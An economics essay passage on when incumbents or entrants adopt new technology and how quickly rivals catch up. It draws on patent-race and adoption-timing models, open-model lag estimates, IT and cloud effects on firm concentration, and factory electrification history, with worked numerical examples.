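Arrow assumed that nobody could enter the monopolist's market. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped this assumption in 1982, and *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006) sets out their argument. If an entrant gets the new method, the incumbent loses its monopoly. In the example, the entrant charges just under $60 and the incumbent's profit falls to nothing. The incumbent would earn $900 million if it got the method itself, so it would pay more for it than the entrant, which stands to gain $800 million. Economists call this the efficiency effect. It arises because a monopolist earns more than two competing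 firms can earn between them.

| Yearly gain from being the only firm with the new method | Cost falls from $60 to $40 | Cost falls from $60 to $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Monopolist whose market nobody can enter | $500 million | $1,625 million |
| Entrant | $800 million | $2,025 million |
| Monopolist that would otherwise lose its market to the entrant | $900 million | $2,025 million |

In the last column, the new method is so cheap that the old one no longer limits what the new method's owner can charge. An entrant that owned the new method would also have a monopoly, so it would pay as much for it as the incumbent would.

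Which effect prevails depends largely on how certain the threat is. Gilbert and Newbery assumed that whoever spends most is sure to get the technology. If spending only improves the odds, an incumbent that does nothing may still keep its old profits for some time, so the replacement effect applies again. Gilbert reports that in such models the incumbent invests less than a challenger when the innovation would make the old technology worthless, but may invest more than twice as much when the old technology remains a close substitute.

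Neither model fits rented AI well, because both assume that one firm can keep the technology to itself. If both firms in the example use the new method and compete on price, the price falls to $40 and neither makes a profit. The incumbent cannot save its monopoly by adopting first, because the entrant can still adopt too. It can still try to secure something exclusive, such as a contract for data that no other firm may use.

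An incumbent can also buy the entrant. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that if firms can sell their patent rights, an entrant that is better at research always wins the race against the incumbent. It can then sell the patent to the firm with the most to lose. The incumbent may keep its market this way without having been first, which fits the OECD's finding that large incumbents frequently acquire AI start-ups.

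An incumbent can sell a new AI product to customers who will pay extra and keep selling the old one to everyone else, while an entrant has only the new one. Gilbert cites a model in which this gives the incumbent more to gain from the new product than the entrant has. But the entrant has the stronger motive when the new product makes the old one obsolete and competition had already kept profits low.

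Among firms already in a market, the weaker ones may adopt a new technology first. Reinganum (1983), in *Technology Adoption Under Imperfect Information*, found that if two firms' costs differ enough, the high-cost firm adopts an uncertain technology and the low-cost firm does not. But Gilbert also describes work by Jan Boone in which the intensity of competition determines which firm values a better process most. When competition is fierce, it is the most efficient firm, which tends to stay ahead, but when competition is weak, the least efficient firm values the process most and can catch up.

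### Why similar firms adopt at different times

Firms with the same information and costs may still adopt a new technology one after another. Reinganum (1981) showed in *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology* that this happens when each adoption makes the next one less valuable. The first firm to cut its costs takes customers from rivals that still have high costs, whereas the last firm to do so only catches up with its rivals.

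Suppose two identical firms each earn $10 million a year. If only one adopts a new technology, it earns $22 million and the other earns $6 million. Once both adopt, each earns $11 million. Adopting first adds $12 million a year to a firm's profit, and adopting second adds $5 million. Adoption costs $100 million today, but this cost falls at a continuous rate of 50% a year as tools improve and suppliers learn to install them.

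By waiting a little longer, a firm saves interest at 10% and benefits from the fall in cost at 50%, so it saves 60% of the current cost a year. It should adopt once the extra profit is worth more than this saving. The first firm does so when the cost has dropped to $12 million / 0.6, or $20 million, which takes 3.2 years. The second waits until the cost is $8.3 million, which takes five years. The time between them is

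lag = ln(first firm's gain / second firm's gain) / rate at which the cost falls

In this example, the lag is ln(12/5) / 0.5, or about 21 months. If the cost fell twice as fast, the lag would be half as long. Leads in AI should therefore be short if the full cost of adoption, including reorganisation, falls as quickly as the price of the models. Reorganisation probably gets cheaper more slowly than the models do, because people still have to change how they work.

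Reinganum assumed that each firm commits to a date in advance. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) instead assumes that firms can watch each other and respond. In the example, the first adopter's business is worth $106 million and the second's $96 million, so each firm wants to be first. If one plans to adopt after 3.2 years, the other does better by adopting slightly earlier. Each then has reason to move ahead of the other until being first is worth no more than being second.

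| Two identical firms | First adoption | Second adoption | Value of first firm | Value of second firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever adopts | never | never | $100 million | $100 million |
| Each commits to a date | 3.2 years | 5.0 years | $106 million | $96 million |
| Each can react to the other | 1.1 years | 5.0 years | $90 million | $90 million |

In the race, the first firm adopts the technology when doing so still costs $57 million. Its lead lasts nearly four years instead of 21 months, yet it ends up no better off than its rival. Both firms would have been better off if the technology had never existed. A long lead is therefore poor evidence that adopting early benefited the firm. The same could happen to software firms that spend heavily on AI mainly because they fear a rival will do so first.

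Fudenberg and Tirole found two limits to this result. Rewards need not be equal when there are more than two firms, and if being first brings only a small gain, firms may both adopt late. In the example, if the sole adopter earned $18 million a year instead of $22 million, both firms could wait about eight years and adopt together. Each would then be worth about $104 million.

Firms also have less reason to race to adopt a technology when they doubt it will work. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) surveys this research and describes a model in which the first adoption reveals to everyone whether the technology works. Firms race if success is likely, but if it is unlikely enough, each waits for another to take the risk, and the second adopter does better than the first. Many firms still do not know where AI will help them, so a manager may reasonably let competitors run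 the first trials.

Firms may also delay because they expect something better soon. Hoppe cites a study of circuit board makers in which uncertainty about technical progress discouraged firms from adopting the available assembly technology. Rapid AI releases should cause less delay among firms that rent models, since these firms can switch when a better one appears. The releases could cause more delay at a firm deciding whether to rebuild a whole department around today's agents.

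Evidence that firms race to adopt new technology is mixed. Hoppe describes a study of American newspapers between 1964 and 1967 in towns that had once had two papers. Where one had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt offset presses, which suggests that local competition had encouraged papers to adopt sooner. But a study of computer-controlled machine tools in Britain found little sign that firms responded to their place in the order of adoption.

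Being first to sell a new product is also risky. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis, whose research Hoppe cites, studied 50 markets and found that almost half of pioneers failed and that later entrants were more successful on average. Earlier studies had often left out pioneers that had disappeared, which made moving first look safer than it was.

### How quickly rivals catch up

The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms and found that rivals generally learned within 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop a new product or process. Details of how it worked generally leaked out within about a year.

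Even after rivals learn about a new product, they need time and money to copy it. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* reports data on 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, copying a product took about 70% as long as developing the original and cost about 65% as much. Both figures varied widely, and about one product in seven cost at least as much to copy as to invent, often because the innovator had know-how from related products that it had not disclosed in any patent. Patents also gave limited protection, since rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

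These figures allow an estimate of how faster development would affect a lead. Suppose a product takes three years to develop, rivals learn of the project after 18 months, and copying it takes them 70% as long, or 2.1 years. They launch 3.6 years after the project began, which gives the innovator a lead of about seven months. If AI makes everyone's development five times faster, the innovator launches after about seven months. Rivals learn of the product at launch and take about five months to copy it, so the lead shrinks to about five months.

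The result is different for a method used only inside the firm, because customers and rivals do not see it at launch. If rivals still hear of it 18 months after the project starts and then take five months to copy it, the firm stays ahead for about 16 months. Before AI, the lead would have been seven months, because rivals heard about the project halfway through. Faster development can therefore shorten a firm's lead in visible products but lengthen its lead in internal methods. The second effect depends on information leaking no faster than it did in Mansfield's day, which is doubtful for methods that consultants, suppliers and conference speakers spread.

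Research findings spread more slowly when measured by their use in further research. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* traced citations and found a typical lag between firms of 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. A rival can copy a software feature without building new research on it, so these figures are probably closer to an upper limit for software.

The lags are much shorter for AI models themselves. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks how far open models trail the best proprietary ones. The average lag was about three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI put it at four months in early 2026. By October 2026, the best open model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The gap therefore does not seem to be closing steadily, and it differs between kinds of work.

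In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) see a clearer trend using a different measure, the time open models took to match the first leading proprietary model of each period. This took eight and a half months from September 2024 for models that reason step by step, and five to six months for the first dependable agents. They estimate that the time has halved with each period, which they attribute to other laboratories identifying and reproducing the important advances. But equal scores do not make two models equally useful, since they still prefer Anthropic's model for their daily work to an open one that scores higher on their tests.

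A lag measured in months can also make a rival look closer than it is. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, notes that an open model released in June scored 51 on a general index, a score a proprietary model had reached only 3.4 months earlier. By June, however, the best proprietary model scored 60. A firm choosing between the two cares about that nine-point gap rather than the lag in months.

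These lags apply to the companies that make models. A software firm that gets its advantage from a proprietary model has at least that much warning before rivals have something similar for less money. In the earlier example, a four-month lead was worth $3.3 million, so it would not justify spending $5 million on work that has no value once rivals catch up.

The evidence on firms that use AI is less precise. According to Castellacci, their advantages erode as rivals copy their applications and suppliers begin to sell equivalents for a fraction of what the originals cost to build. Copying should hurt small firms most, because the applications they can afford are also the cheapest to imitate. Ready-made alternatives mainly affect firms that build their own AI, though these firms can then move their engineers to other work. A firm that does nothing new eventually loses its advantage, because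 others can buy equivalent applications.

New software products show a similar pattern. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) examined products launched on one website and found that generative AI made them more distinctive, especially those by people working alone. This difference gradually faded. A founder whose product no longer stands out has less power to charge for it, although distinctiveness is not the same as profit.

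Microsoft's lead in coding assistants weakened quickly. GitHub Copilot had 20 million users when Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex launched in mid-2025. The investor Tunguz found that within six months, daily installations of Copilot in a widely used code editor had peaked and begun to fall, while those of the two newcomers together had passed 100,000. Installations mostly reflect current choices and do not measure how many of the 20 million users left, so Copilot may have lost its lead among new customers well before it lost revenue from existing ones.

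Existing customers have remained valuable to software companies. Tunguz also examined 25 listed companies and found that net revenue retention fell from 125% in 2022 to 112% in 2025. Revenue from the previous year's customers was therefore still growing by 12% a year, down from 25% in 2022, although price rises can hide the loss of some customers.

### Which leads grow and which disappear

A lead can grow if being ahead helps a firm improve faster. Suppose the extra profit starts at $10 million a year and grows by 30% a year (continuously compounded) for as long as the lead lasts. A three-year lead is then worth $41 million, compared with $26 million without growth. By the time rivals catch up, the extra profit has reached nearly $25 million a year. If it then fades at a rate of 20%, the profit earned after that point is worth $61 million instead of $25 million. With a four-month lead, the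 extra profit grows by only about 10% before it begins to fade. Compounding growth therefore adds little unless something else first stops rivals from catching up for long enough.

Learning from use, as in the feedback loop that Hadfield and Koh describe, is one such process. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the Wharton professor Kartik Hosanagar argues models improve too quickly for a firm to keep an advantage it gained by training a model once, but an advantage can last if the product learns from its users' actions. Hosanagar thinks software is the best field for this because a computer can check whether code compiles and passes its tests, so the system can improve without waiting for people to judge its work.

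If an AI system can learn to program from automatic tests, a competitor with no customers can train its own system on similar tests. Data on users' actions is harder for rivals to match when it contains information that no test provides, such as which of two correct invoices an accountant prefers. Even then, the advantage stops growing once more examples no longer improve the product.

Network effects can make a lead grow without any improvement in the product. They are strong in payments between friends and weak in a tool that each employee uses alone. A lead can also grow if the firm spends its profits on winning customers or developing the next product, though a start-up can use investors' money to do the same.

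Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that even a tiny head start can sometimes decide a patent race, because the firm behind knows it cannot win and stops spending. The result depends on whether the follower can leapfrog, meaning move ahead without first repeating everything the leader did. Gilbert adds that a leader with a large stock of knowledge may spend less and rely on what it already knows, which gives a hard-working follower time to catch up.

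Reis warns founders that a new AI model can do what a firm spent months building around an old one. When that happens, a follower can leapfrog the leader more easily, because it can start with the new model and skip that work. The leader keeps whatever the model does not contain, such as its customers' records and its links to their other programs.

Other leads disappear because the knowledge leaves the firm. An engineer who changes jobs can't legally take the code, but will remember which approaches failed. That memory may be most of what a new employer needs, since coding agents can write the code again. Visible features are even easier to copy. ArtCraft, for example, has cloned Adobe's programs.

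Firms can respond by creating a series of short leads. Mookherjee and Ray (1991), in *On the Competitive Pressure Created by the Diffusion of Innovations*, studied a dominant firm whose latest technology leaks to smaller rivals. When firms compete on price, the dominant firm spaces out its improvements, so the industry alternates between innovation and copying. Faster leaks may make the dominant firm innovate more or less, because it profits from each improvement for less time but needs the next one sooner.

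Suppose a firm introduces an improvement every year and leads for four months each time. If it earns extra profit of $10 million a year while it leads, the whole series is worth about $34 million before costs, which is more than a single three-year lead. But the firm has to pay for each improvement, so its size matters here too. In the earlier example of an improvement that saves $1 a year per customer, a four-month lead is worth $3.3 million to a firm with ten million customers and $0.33 million to one with a million. If each improvement costs $1 million, yearly improvements are profitable for the large firm but not for the small one. Short imitation lags therefore favour incumbents in improving what they already sell, while an entrant's best chance is to reach customers who have not yet chosen a supplier.

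## What computers and cloud services did to firm size and market leadership

Firms have had decades to copy one another's use of computers, so the history of information technology (IT) shows which effects remained after early adopters lost their lead. The main findings seem to conflict. A well-known study from 1994 found that firms became smaller after their industries invested in computers. Studies of later decades found that IT helped large firms most and that industry leaders became harder to displace. Cloud computing then seems to have helped small firms again, though not every study agrees.

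### Smaller firms two to three years later

In a 1991 draft, Brynjolfsson, Malone and colleagues noted that the average American firm was employing fewer people than before, and suspected that computers were partly responsible. In the published version, *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* (1994), they compared each industry's IT capital with four measures of firm size, including employees per firm and sales per firm. Average firm size fell after an industry invested in IT, most clearly two to three years later.

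Coase's reasoning about when a firm does a job itself rather than paying a supplier suggests why. Suppose a manufacturer makes a component for $90. A supplier would sell it for $80, but finding the supplier, placing orders and checking deliveries would add $15, so the manufacturer keeps making it. If computers cut the $15 to $5, buying costs $85 and the manufacturer closes the department that made the component. It now has fewer employees, and if a new firm supplies the component, average sales per firm may fall too. Closing departments and arranging contracts takes time, which could explain the delay.

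Data on individual firms fit this account. *Do Large Firms Become Smaller by Using Information Technology?* followed 277 manufacturers for nine years. As a firm grew, it had more work to coordinate and used more IT to do so. The IT then lowered its coordination costs, and the firm eventually became smaller.

But IT can also make a large firm easier to run. Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang cite the pharmacy chain CVS, which used IT to copy one digital system to 4,000 pharmacies. *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* (Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues, 2025) shows that manufacturing firms have become smaller on average, while firms in wholesale, retail and services have grown enough to raise the average for the whole economy.

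Average firm size is also a poor guide to how an industry's leaders fare. Suppose an industry has ten firms with 100 employees each. Later, one firm has 400 employees and 39 small firms share the other 600. The average has fallen from 100 to 25, but the largest firm's share of employment has risen from 10% to 40%. Computers could therefore have made the average firm smaller while making the industry more concentrated.

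### Leaders became harder to displace

Many American industries have become more concentrated since 1980. *Industry Concentration and Information Technology* (Bessen 2020) attributes most of the increase to proprietary IT, systems that firms develop for their own use. Firms spend about $250 billion a year on proprietary software, and the four largest firms in each industry benefit disproportionately. Bessen also found that in industries that used more IT, the top four firms had larger sites and higher output per worker relative to their rivals.

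Successful firms may have more money for software, which would produce the same pattern. Bessen therefore compared industries by the share of their workers who work sitting down. Industries with more desk work had reason to computerise early, whether or not their leaders were already pulling ahead. If those industries later became more concentrated, computers are a likely cause. The method fails if desk-based industries became more concentrated for another reason.

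Bessen, Denk and colleagues (2021), in *Declining Industrial Disruption*, studied turnover among leading firms rather than their market share. They calculated the likelihood that a firm in its industry's top four by sales would be out of that group four years later. That likelihood has fallen since 2000, and in his 2022 book *The New Goliaths*, Bessen put it at less than half its late-1990s level.

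Bessen and colleagues also tested other explanations by comparing the leaders with second-tier firms. The gaps in acquisitions, research spending and lobbying did not change in step with the fall in turnover. The gap in spending on intangible assets widened greatly, above all for proprietary software. They think proprietary software accounts for most of the fall in turnover.

Bessen argues that software lets a large firm offer variety without giving up the savings of scale. An independent shopkeeper has to stock a product to learn whether it is good, so the shop must offer a small selection or risk selling poor goods. A traditional chain can test a product once for all its shops, but it sells much the same range everywhere. Walmart's systems share information from each store and still let managers adjust to local demand. A smaller rival then has to match Walmart's range as well as its prices,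 much as newcomers in Sutton's model have to match the leaders' spending on quality.

Firms far from the technology sector also invest in software. The Progressive Policy Institute (2021) reports that between 2015 and 2019 software investment rose 75% in waste management, where leading companies were building digital platforms, and 71% in hotels and other accommodation.

By Bessen's count, 45% of industries, with 71% of revenue, were software-intensive in 2012. The count leaves out industries where software is a major part of the product, so his argument is mainly about retailers, banks and manufacturers that write software for their own use. It applies less directly to a firm like Adobe, whose rivals can try to copy the product itself.

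### Sales grew faster than staff

Using Census data on about 5,000 American firms, Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues (2023) found that firms that invested more in IT increased their sales, while the effect on employment was smaller and less certain. They call this "scale without mass". In their model, IT lowers a firm's costs by letting it copy the routines of its most efficient site to all the others.

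In an earlier version of the study, which covers 2004 to 2013, each additional $60 of IT spending per worker was associated with two more employees and $1 million more in revenue per firm. For a firm with 1,000 workers, that spending would be only $60,000. The return seems too large to come from IT alone, so these firms probably made other changes too. If they spent five to ten times as much on changes in management, as Gurbaxani estimated, the full cost would be $360,000 to $660,000.

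Large firms gained more from IT than small ones. Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang divided the firms in each industry into five groups by sales. The effect of IT on revenue rose with each step up in size and was clearly above zero only for the larger firms. Small firms increased employment most in proportion to their size. So a small firm that spent more on IT tended to add staff without a clear gain in revenue, while a large one increased its sales faster than its staff.

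The study does not show which kind of IT favoured large firms, because it combines spending on equipment and software. It also uses the same desk-work data that Bessen used to separate cause from effect, so a flaw in that method would affect both studies.

### A century of growing sales without a growing share of workers

Large American firms were increasing their share of the economy long before computers. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) estimated that share from a century of tax statistics in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*. The top 1% of corporations by assets held 70% of all corporate assets in 1931 and 97% in 2018. The top 1% by sales made 60% of all corporate sales in 1959 and 80% in 2018.

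| Share of assets held by the largest 1% of corporations | 1930s | 1950s | 1970s | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 67% | 70% | 85% | 91% | 95% |
| Services | 46% | 46% | 57% | 80% | 87% |
| Retail and wholesale trade | 49% | 44% | 54% | 74% | 86% |

Concentration rose most before the 1970s in manufacturing and after the 1970s in services and trade. In an earlier working paper, Kwon and colleagues found that these increases closely matched the timing of investment in research and IT. They argue in an article for ProMarket that this investment strengthens economies of scale, because a firm pays for it upfront and then produces each unit more cheaply. They found no significant link between concentration and the number of antitrust cases the government brought.

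The largest firms' share of assets rose in every main sector between the 1970s and the 1990s, and the average firm was shrinking during part of that time. The number of corporations more than doubled, from 1.7 million in 1970 to 3.7 million in 1990. As in the example with 39 small firms, many new small firms could have lowered the average size while the largest firms' share of assets grew.

The top 1% contained about 58,000 corporations in 2010, however, so its growing share does not mean that a handful of giants took over. That share can also rise when new small firms increase the total number of corporations, because the top 1% then includes more firms. Kwon and colleagues therefore also measured the top 1% as a share of the top 10%, and found the same trend. Profit as a share of sales had no long-term trend over the century, so the largest firms' growing share did not make corporations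 as a whole more profitable.

Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann (2026), in *Business Concentration around the World*, extended the work to ten more countries and also examined employment. In the countries with sales data, the 1% of firms with the highest sales typically made about 50% of all sales in the 1950s and about 80% by the 2010s. But the 1% of firms with the most employees had roughly half of all employees throughout the twentieth century.

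The pattern varies between countries. According to NBER's *Long-Run Evolution of the Size Distribution of Businesses* (2026), the largest firms' share of sales in Switzerland rose from about 50% in the 1960s to nearly 87% by 2020, while their share of employment rose only from about 40% in the 1930s to 47%. In France, the largest firms' share of employment fell from nearly 65% around 1970 to about 55% in 2020.

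If 1% of firms make 80% of sales with half of the workforce, they sell four times as much per worker as other firms. If they made only half of sales with that workforce, they would sell the same amount per worker as the others. The ratio today could be higher than four, because the firms with the highest sales may have less than half of all employees.

Ma and colleagues suggest automation as an explanation. As machines became cheaper, large firms could grow by buying more of them instead of hiring, and they were more willing than small firms to pay the initial cost. In retail and wholesale trade, which had less scope for automation, employment concentration rose almost as much as sales concentration. Outsourcing could also have contributed, because a manufacturer that starts buying its components keeps its sales but needs fewer employees.

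These results suggest that large firms can gain market share without employing a larger share of the workforce. An incumbent that replaced engineers with AI agents and kept its customers would continue this pattern. But the figures count all employees together. A manufacturer may have replaced factory workers with machines while hiring more engineers, so the results do not show that firms can do without a large engineering staff.

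### Cheaper experiments for start-ups

Founders of internet companies used to buy servers, networking equipment and databases before they knew whether anyone wanted their product. In 2006 Amazon began renting out storage and computing power through Amazon Web Services. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) quotes the investor Marc Andreessen as saying that start-ups were paying 100 to 1,000 times less per unit of computing than in the 1990s. Renting still costs more per unit than owning the same equipment, but a start-up can rent a little at first and more as it grows.

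Suppose a start-up needs $5 million worth of servers to launch, and one start-up in ten succeeds. An investor who backs ten of them spends $50 million on servers to find one success. If each start-up can first test its product with $500,000 of rented computing, and only the successful one then buys servers for $5 million, the investor spends $10 million. The successful start-up spends $500,000 more, but the investor no longer buys servers for the nine that fail.

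Ewens and colleagues compared start-ups in industries that benefited most from AWS, such as online retail and social networks, with start-ups in other industries. After 2006, first rounds of venture funding were 20% smaller on average in the industries that benefited. But start-ups that survived for at least three years raised as much in total as before, so AWS mainly made it cheaper to start a company, not to run one at scale. Dropbox, which stores customers' files online, used Amazon's servers until 2015 and then moved to its own to save money.

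Venture capital firms nearly doubled their yearly number of first investments in these industries. They took board seats less often and abandoned more start-ups after the first round. More start-ups failed, but those that raised a second round had gained nearly 20% more in value since the first round than similar start-ups in other industries. Ewens and colleagues conclude that investors were backing more long shots. Investors have responded to generative AI in a similar way, but less strongly.

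Cloud services also seem to have helped young and small firms grow. ITIF (2019) summarises a study of British firms from 2008 to 2015, in which young firms that adopted cloud services had 13% more annual employment growth than similar firms whose broadband could not yet support them. *Cloud technologies, firm growth and industry concentration* (2024) found that buying cloud services increased the long-term growth of French firms, especially smaller ones.

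Owning IT can be riskier for a young business than renting it. In *Economies Before Scale*, Jin and McElheran (2025) studied American manufacturing sites from 2006 to 2014, including start-ups and new sites of existing firms. Young sites were more likely to survive if they outsourced IT and less likely to if they accumulated their own. But owned IT made the surviving young sites more productive, and Jin and McElheran argue that it helps a business develop its own capabilities over time.

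### What happened to concentration

The best evidence that cloud computing reduced concentration comes from China. In 2013 the government let foreign cloud providers enter the market with local partners, and the price of computing power fell sharply. Lu, Phillips and Yang (2025), in *The Impact of Cloud Computing and AI on Industry Dynamics and Concentration*, examined how this affected industries that used a lot of cloud computing and those that used a lot of AI.

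| After computing became cheaper in China | Industries using more cloud computing | Industries using more AI |
|---|---|---|
| New firms | more | no change |
| Firms closing | more, especially small ones | fewer medium and large ones, more small ones |
| Concentration | fell | rose |

Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to what else a firm needed to use each technology. A small firm could start using cloud services without buying equipment or hiring many specialists. AI at the time required large amounts of data and expensive experts, so cheaper computing helped mainly the firms that already had them. The sales data end in 2016, well before firms could pay to use a language model that someone else had trained.

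Evidence from elsewhere is less favourable to small firms. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, describe a study by Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes, which found that cheaper computing after the launch of AWS favoured large firms with a lot of data and access to AI, and raised concentration. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, had the opposite effect because it made raw data easier to process, which helped small firms that had used little AI.

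AWS could have helped both start-ups and large firms that hold a lot of data. Concentration can rise even as more firms start up, if most of the newcomers stay small or fail. The cloud industry is also concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 62% of its revenue, according to *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* in Issues in Science and Technology, and the OECD's figure for the three largest providers is higher.

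Firooz and colleagues found that the link between AI and concentration has recently weakened. They measured AI use by the share of job advertisements that asked for AI skills, and compared industries using data on listed American firms. Between 2010 and 2018, in industries where this share grew one standard deviation faster, the largest firm's share of sales rose by about 8 percentage points more. Between 2019 and 2025, the difference was only 0.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Markups still rose about 4% more in industries that increased their use of AI, compared with 5% more in the earlier period. AI may therefore have stopped increasing the leaders' market share while still allowing firms to charge more relative to their production costs.

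In Firooz and colleagues' model, AI's effect on concentration can change as AI gets cheaper. While AI is expensive, only large firms use it, so a fall in its price helps them win more customers. Once it is cheap enough, smaller firms adopt it too and win some of those customers back. Concentration in the model begins to fall when about 15% of firms use AI. Firooz and colleagues put American adoption at about 18%, which implies that further adoption should reduce concentration. But their measure of AI use misses firms that rent coding agents without advertising for AI specialists, so it may not capture use of the newest tools well.

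### Standard tools and in-house systems

The difference between standard tools, which any firm can rent or buy, and in-house systems, which a firm builds for itself, may explain many of these findings. Standard tools help entrants because they require little money upfront, while in-house systems help leaders because they cost a lot to build and a firm with more sales can spread that cost over them. The distinction cannot explain every result. For example, the 1994 study counted both kinds of IT together, and AWS may have helped large firms that had their own data.

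Suppose an in-house system for handling orders costs $50 million a year and saves a retailer $2 an order. A standard tool saves $1.50 an order and costs $0.50 an order to rent, so its net saving is $1. If F is the yearly cost of the in-house system in millions of dollars, and q is the number of orders in millions, the in-house system's net saving per order is

2 − F/q

This is more than $1 when q is larger than F, so only a retailer with more than 50 million orders a year should build its own system. The table shows each retailer's net saving per order from its best choice, before and after AI makes in-house software cheaper.

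| Case | 200 million orders | 20 million orders | 5 million orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house system costs $50 million, no standard tool | $1.75 | none | none |
| Standard tool becomes available | $1.75 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| AI cuts the in-house cost to $10 million | $1.95 | $1.50 | $1.00 |
| AI cuts the in-house cost to $1 million | almost $2.00 | $1.95 | $1.80 |

The standard tool reduces the largest retailer's advantage over both rivals from $1.75 to $0.75 an order. When AI cuts the cost of an in-house system to $10 million, the medium-sized retailer can afford its own and gets within $0.45 of the largest. The smallest still can't afford one, so its gap with the largest widens to $0.95. It builds its own system and almost catches up only when the cost drops to $1 million.

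A company can also start selling a system it built for its own use. Amazon spent more than a decade developing the technology behind AWS for its online shop before renting it to other companies. It gave up some exclusivity in return for a new source of income. Block has done something similar by selling its internal AI tools.

### Which of the two AI resembles

Firms pay for a rented coding agent much as they pay for cloud computing. A start-up can begin with a small monthly bill, test its product and spend more only if customers come. An AI system that a firm builds around its own records, such as KPMG's assistant, is closer to the proprietary software that Bessen studied. The same company may use both, but rented agents should help entrants more than custom systems do.

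Agents differ from cloud computing because they can write in-house software. AWS gave every firm cheap computing, but each still had to pay engineers to build a system as good as Walmart's. If agents can do most of that work, a standard tool will reduce the cost of the systems that made leaders hard to displace. In the example, this first helps medium-sized rivals, which have enough customers to justify a system of their own. The example assumes that the leader doesn't spend its own savings on a better system, though it may.

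Agents could also help a start-up for longer than AWS did. Renting servers made the first test of a product cheaper but did not reduce the total that surviving start-ups raised. A successful software company has to maintain its product, build integrations and add features for as long as it operates, and agents can reduce the cost of all three. The saving will be smaller if the company's AI bill grows as quickly as its business, as Dropbox's bill for rented storage did before it moved to its own servers.

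A rival that used AI agents to rebuild Walmart's software would still lack the sales records from Walmart's stores, and its managers would have to learn to make decisions with the new system. Code is only part of what makes such a system valuable to a retailer or bank. It accounts for much more of the value when a company's product is software, so AI could threaten the position of software companies more than studies of retailers and manufacturers would suggest.

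## What electric power, new steel mills and robots did to established firms

New technologies have also changed how much manufacturers benefit from being large, and some of these shifts ended long ago. Electric motors, a machine for mixing rubber, small steel mills and industrial robots each made some part of production cheaper. For each, it matters who adopted it first, how long the lead lasted and who held the market at the end.

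### Electric motors and the small workshop

A nineteenth-century factory usually ran on one large steam engine or water wheel, which turned a long shaft under the ceiling. Leather belts carried the power from the shaft down to the machines. Steam suited large factories. An average engine of 50 horsepower cost about $1,378 a year before fuel, as much as three to four unskilled workers, according to *Scale-Biased Technical Change and Inequality* (Reichardt, 2025). That would add 30% to 40% to the wage bill of a workshop with ten such workers, but only 3% to 4% in a factory with a hundred. A 10-horsepower engine also burned more than twice as much coal per unit of power as a 100-horsepower engine.

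Many people hoped that smaller machines would rescue the craft workshop. In *Theoretische Kinematik* (1875), the German engineer Reuleaux called small gas and hot-air engines "the true power machines of the people". According to Wengenroth's *How They Won the Market* (1993), people at first valued electric motors less for economic reasons than as a way to overcome centralised industry and revive small businesses.

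A 50-horsepower motor running on purchased electricity had fixed costs of about 2% of one unskilled worker's wages. Devine (1983) reports in *From Shafts to Wires* that by 1891 electricity was usually cheaper than steam for users who needed little power, while steam remained cheaper for large users.

Factories became smaller where electricity was cheap. Reichardt compared American states with more and less potential for hydropower, which lowered the price of electricity. Average factory size followed similar trends in both groups before 1900, but afterwards it fell in the states with more potential, relative to the others. Reichardt estimates that 10% more purchased electricity per worker made the average factory about 4% smaller, whereas 10% more steam power per worker had made it about 11% larger.

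However, factories of all sizes had electric motors at almost the same rate in 1929, though large ones more often generated their own electricity. Smaller factories also did not mean that large companies lost ground, since a corporation can own many factories. Kwon and colleagues found that concentration in manufacturing kept rising.

Cheap power also makes firms more likely to fail. Kassem (2018) found that when Indonesia extended its electricity grid, more manufacturers started up and more closed. The total number of manufacturers still rose, and production moved towards the more productive ones.

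### Why factories took decades to change

Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories in 1899, 25% in 1909 and 78% in 1929. The economist Paul David made this slow adoption famous in 1990, when he used it to explain why computers had raised productivity so little. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), he argues that firms get the full benefit of a technology with uses in most industries only when they also have new buildings, equipment, skills and forms of organisation, which usually takes decades.

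At first, according to Devine, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Some owners then gave each group of machines its own motor, which typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. But fuel was at most about 3% of production costs, so this lowered total costs by less than 1%.

The larger gain came from giving every machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order the work was done instead of along a shaft, and overhead cranes could run where the shafts had been. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, an engineering professor, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. Yet some engineers still defended group drive, in which one motor turned a shaft that ran several machines, in 1926, and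 a shoe factory in Maine kept its shafts until 1962.

Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, followed 714 cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, when the share using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. Mills that electrified became 9% more productive than those that did not, after allowing for their workers, machinery and power. Mills that ran entirely on electricity had higher output per worker than those that kept some steam or water power. In other industries, corporations were much more likely to electrify than partnerships or individual owners, mainly because they had more capital. Small workshops, which electric motors were supposed to rescue, often could not afford to install them.

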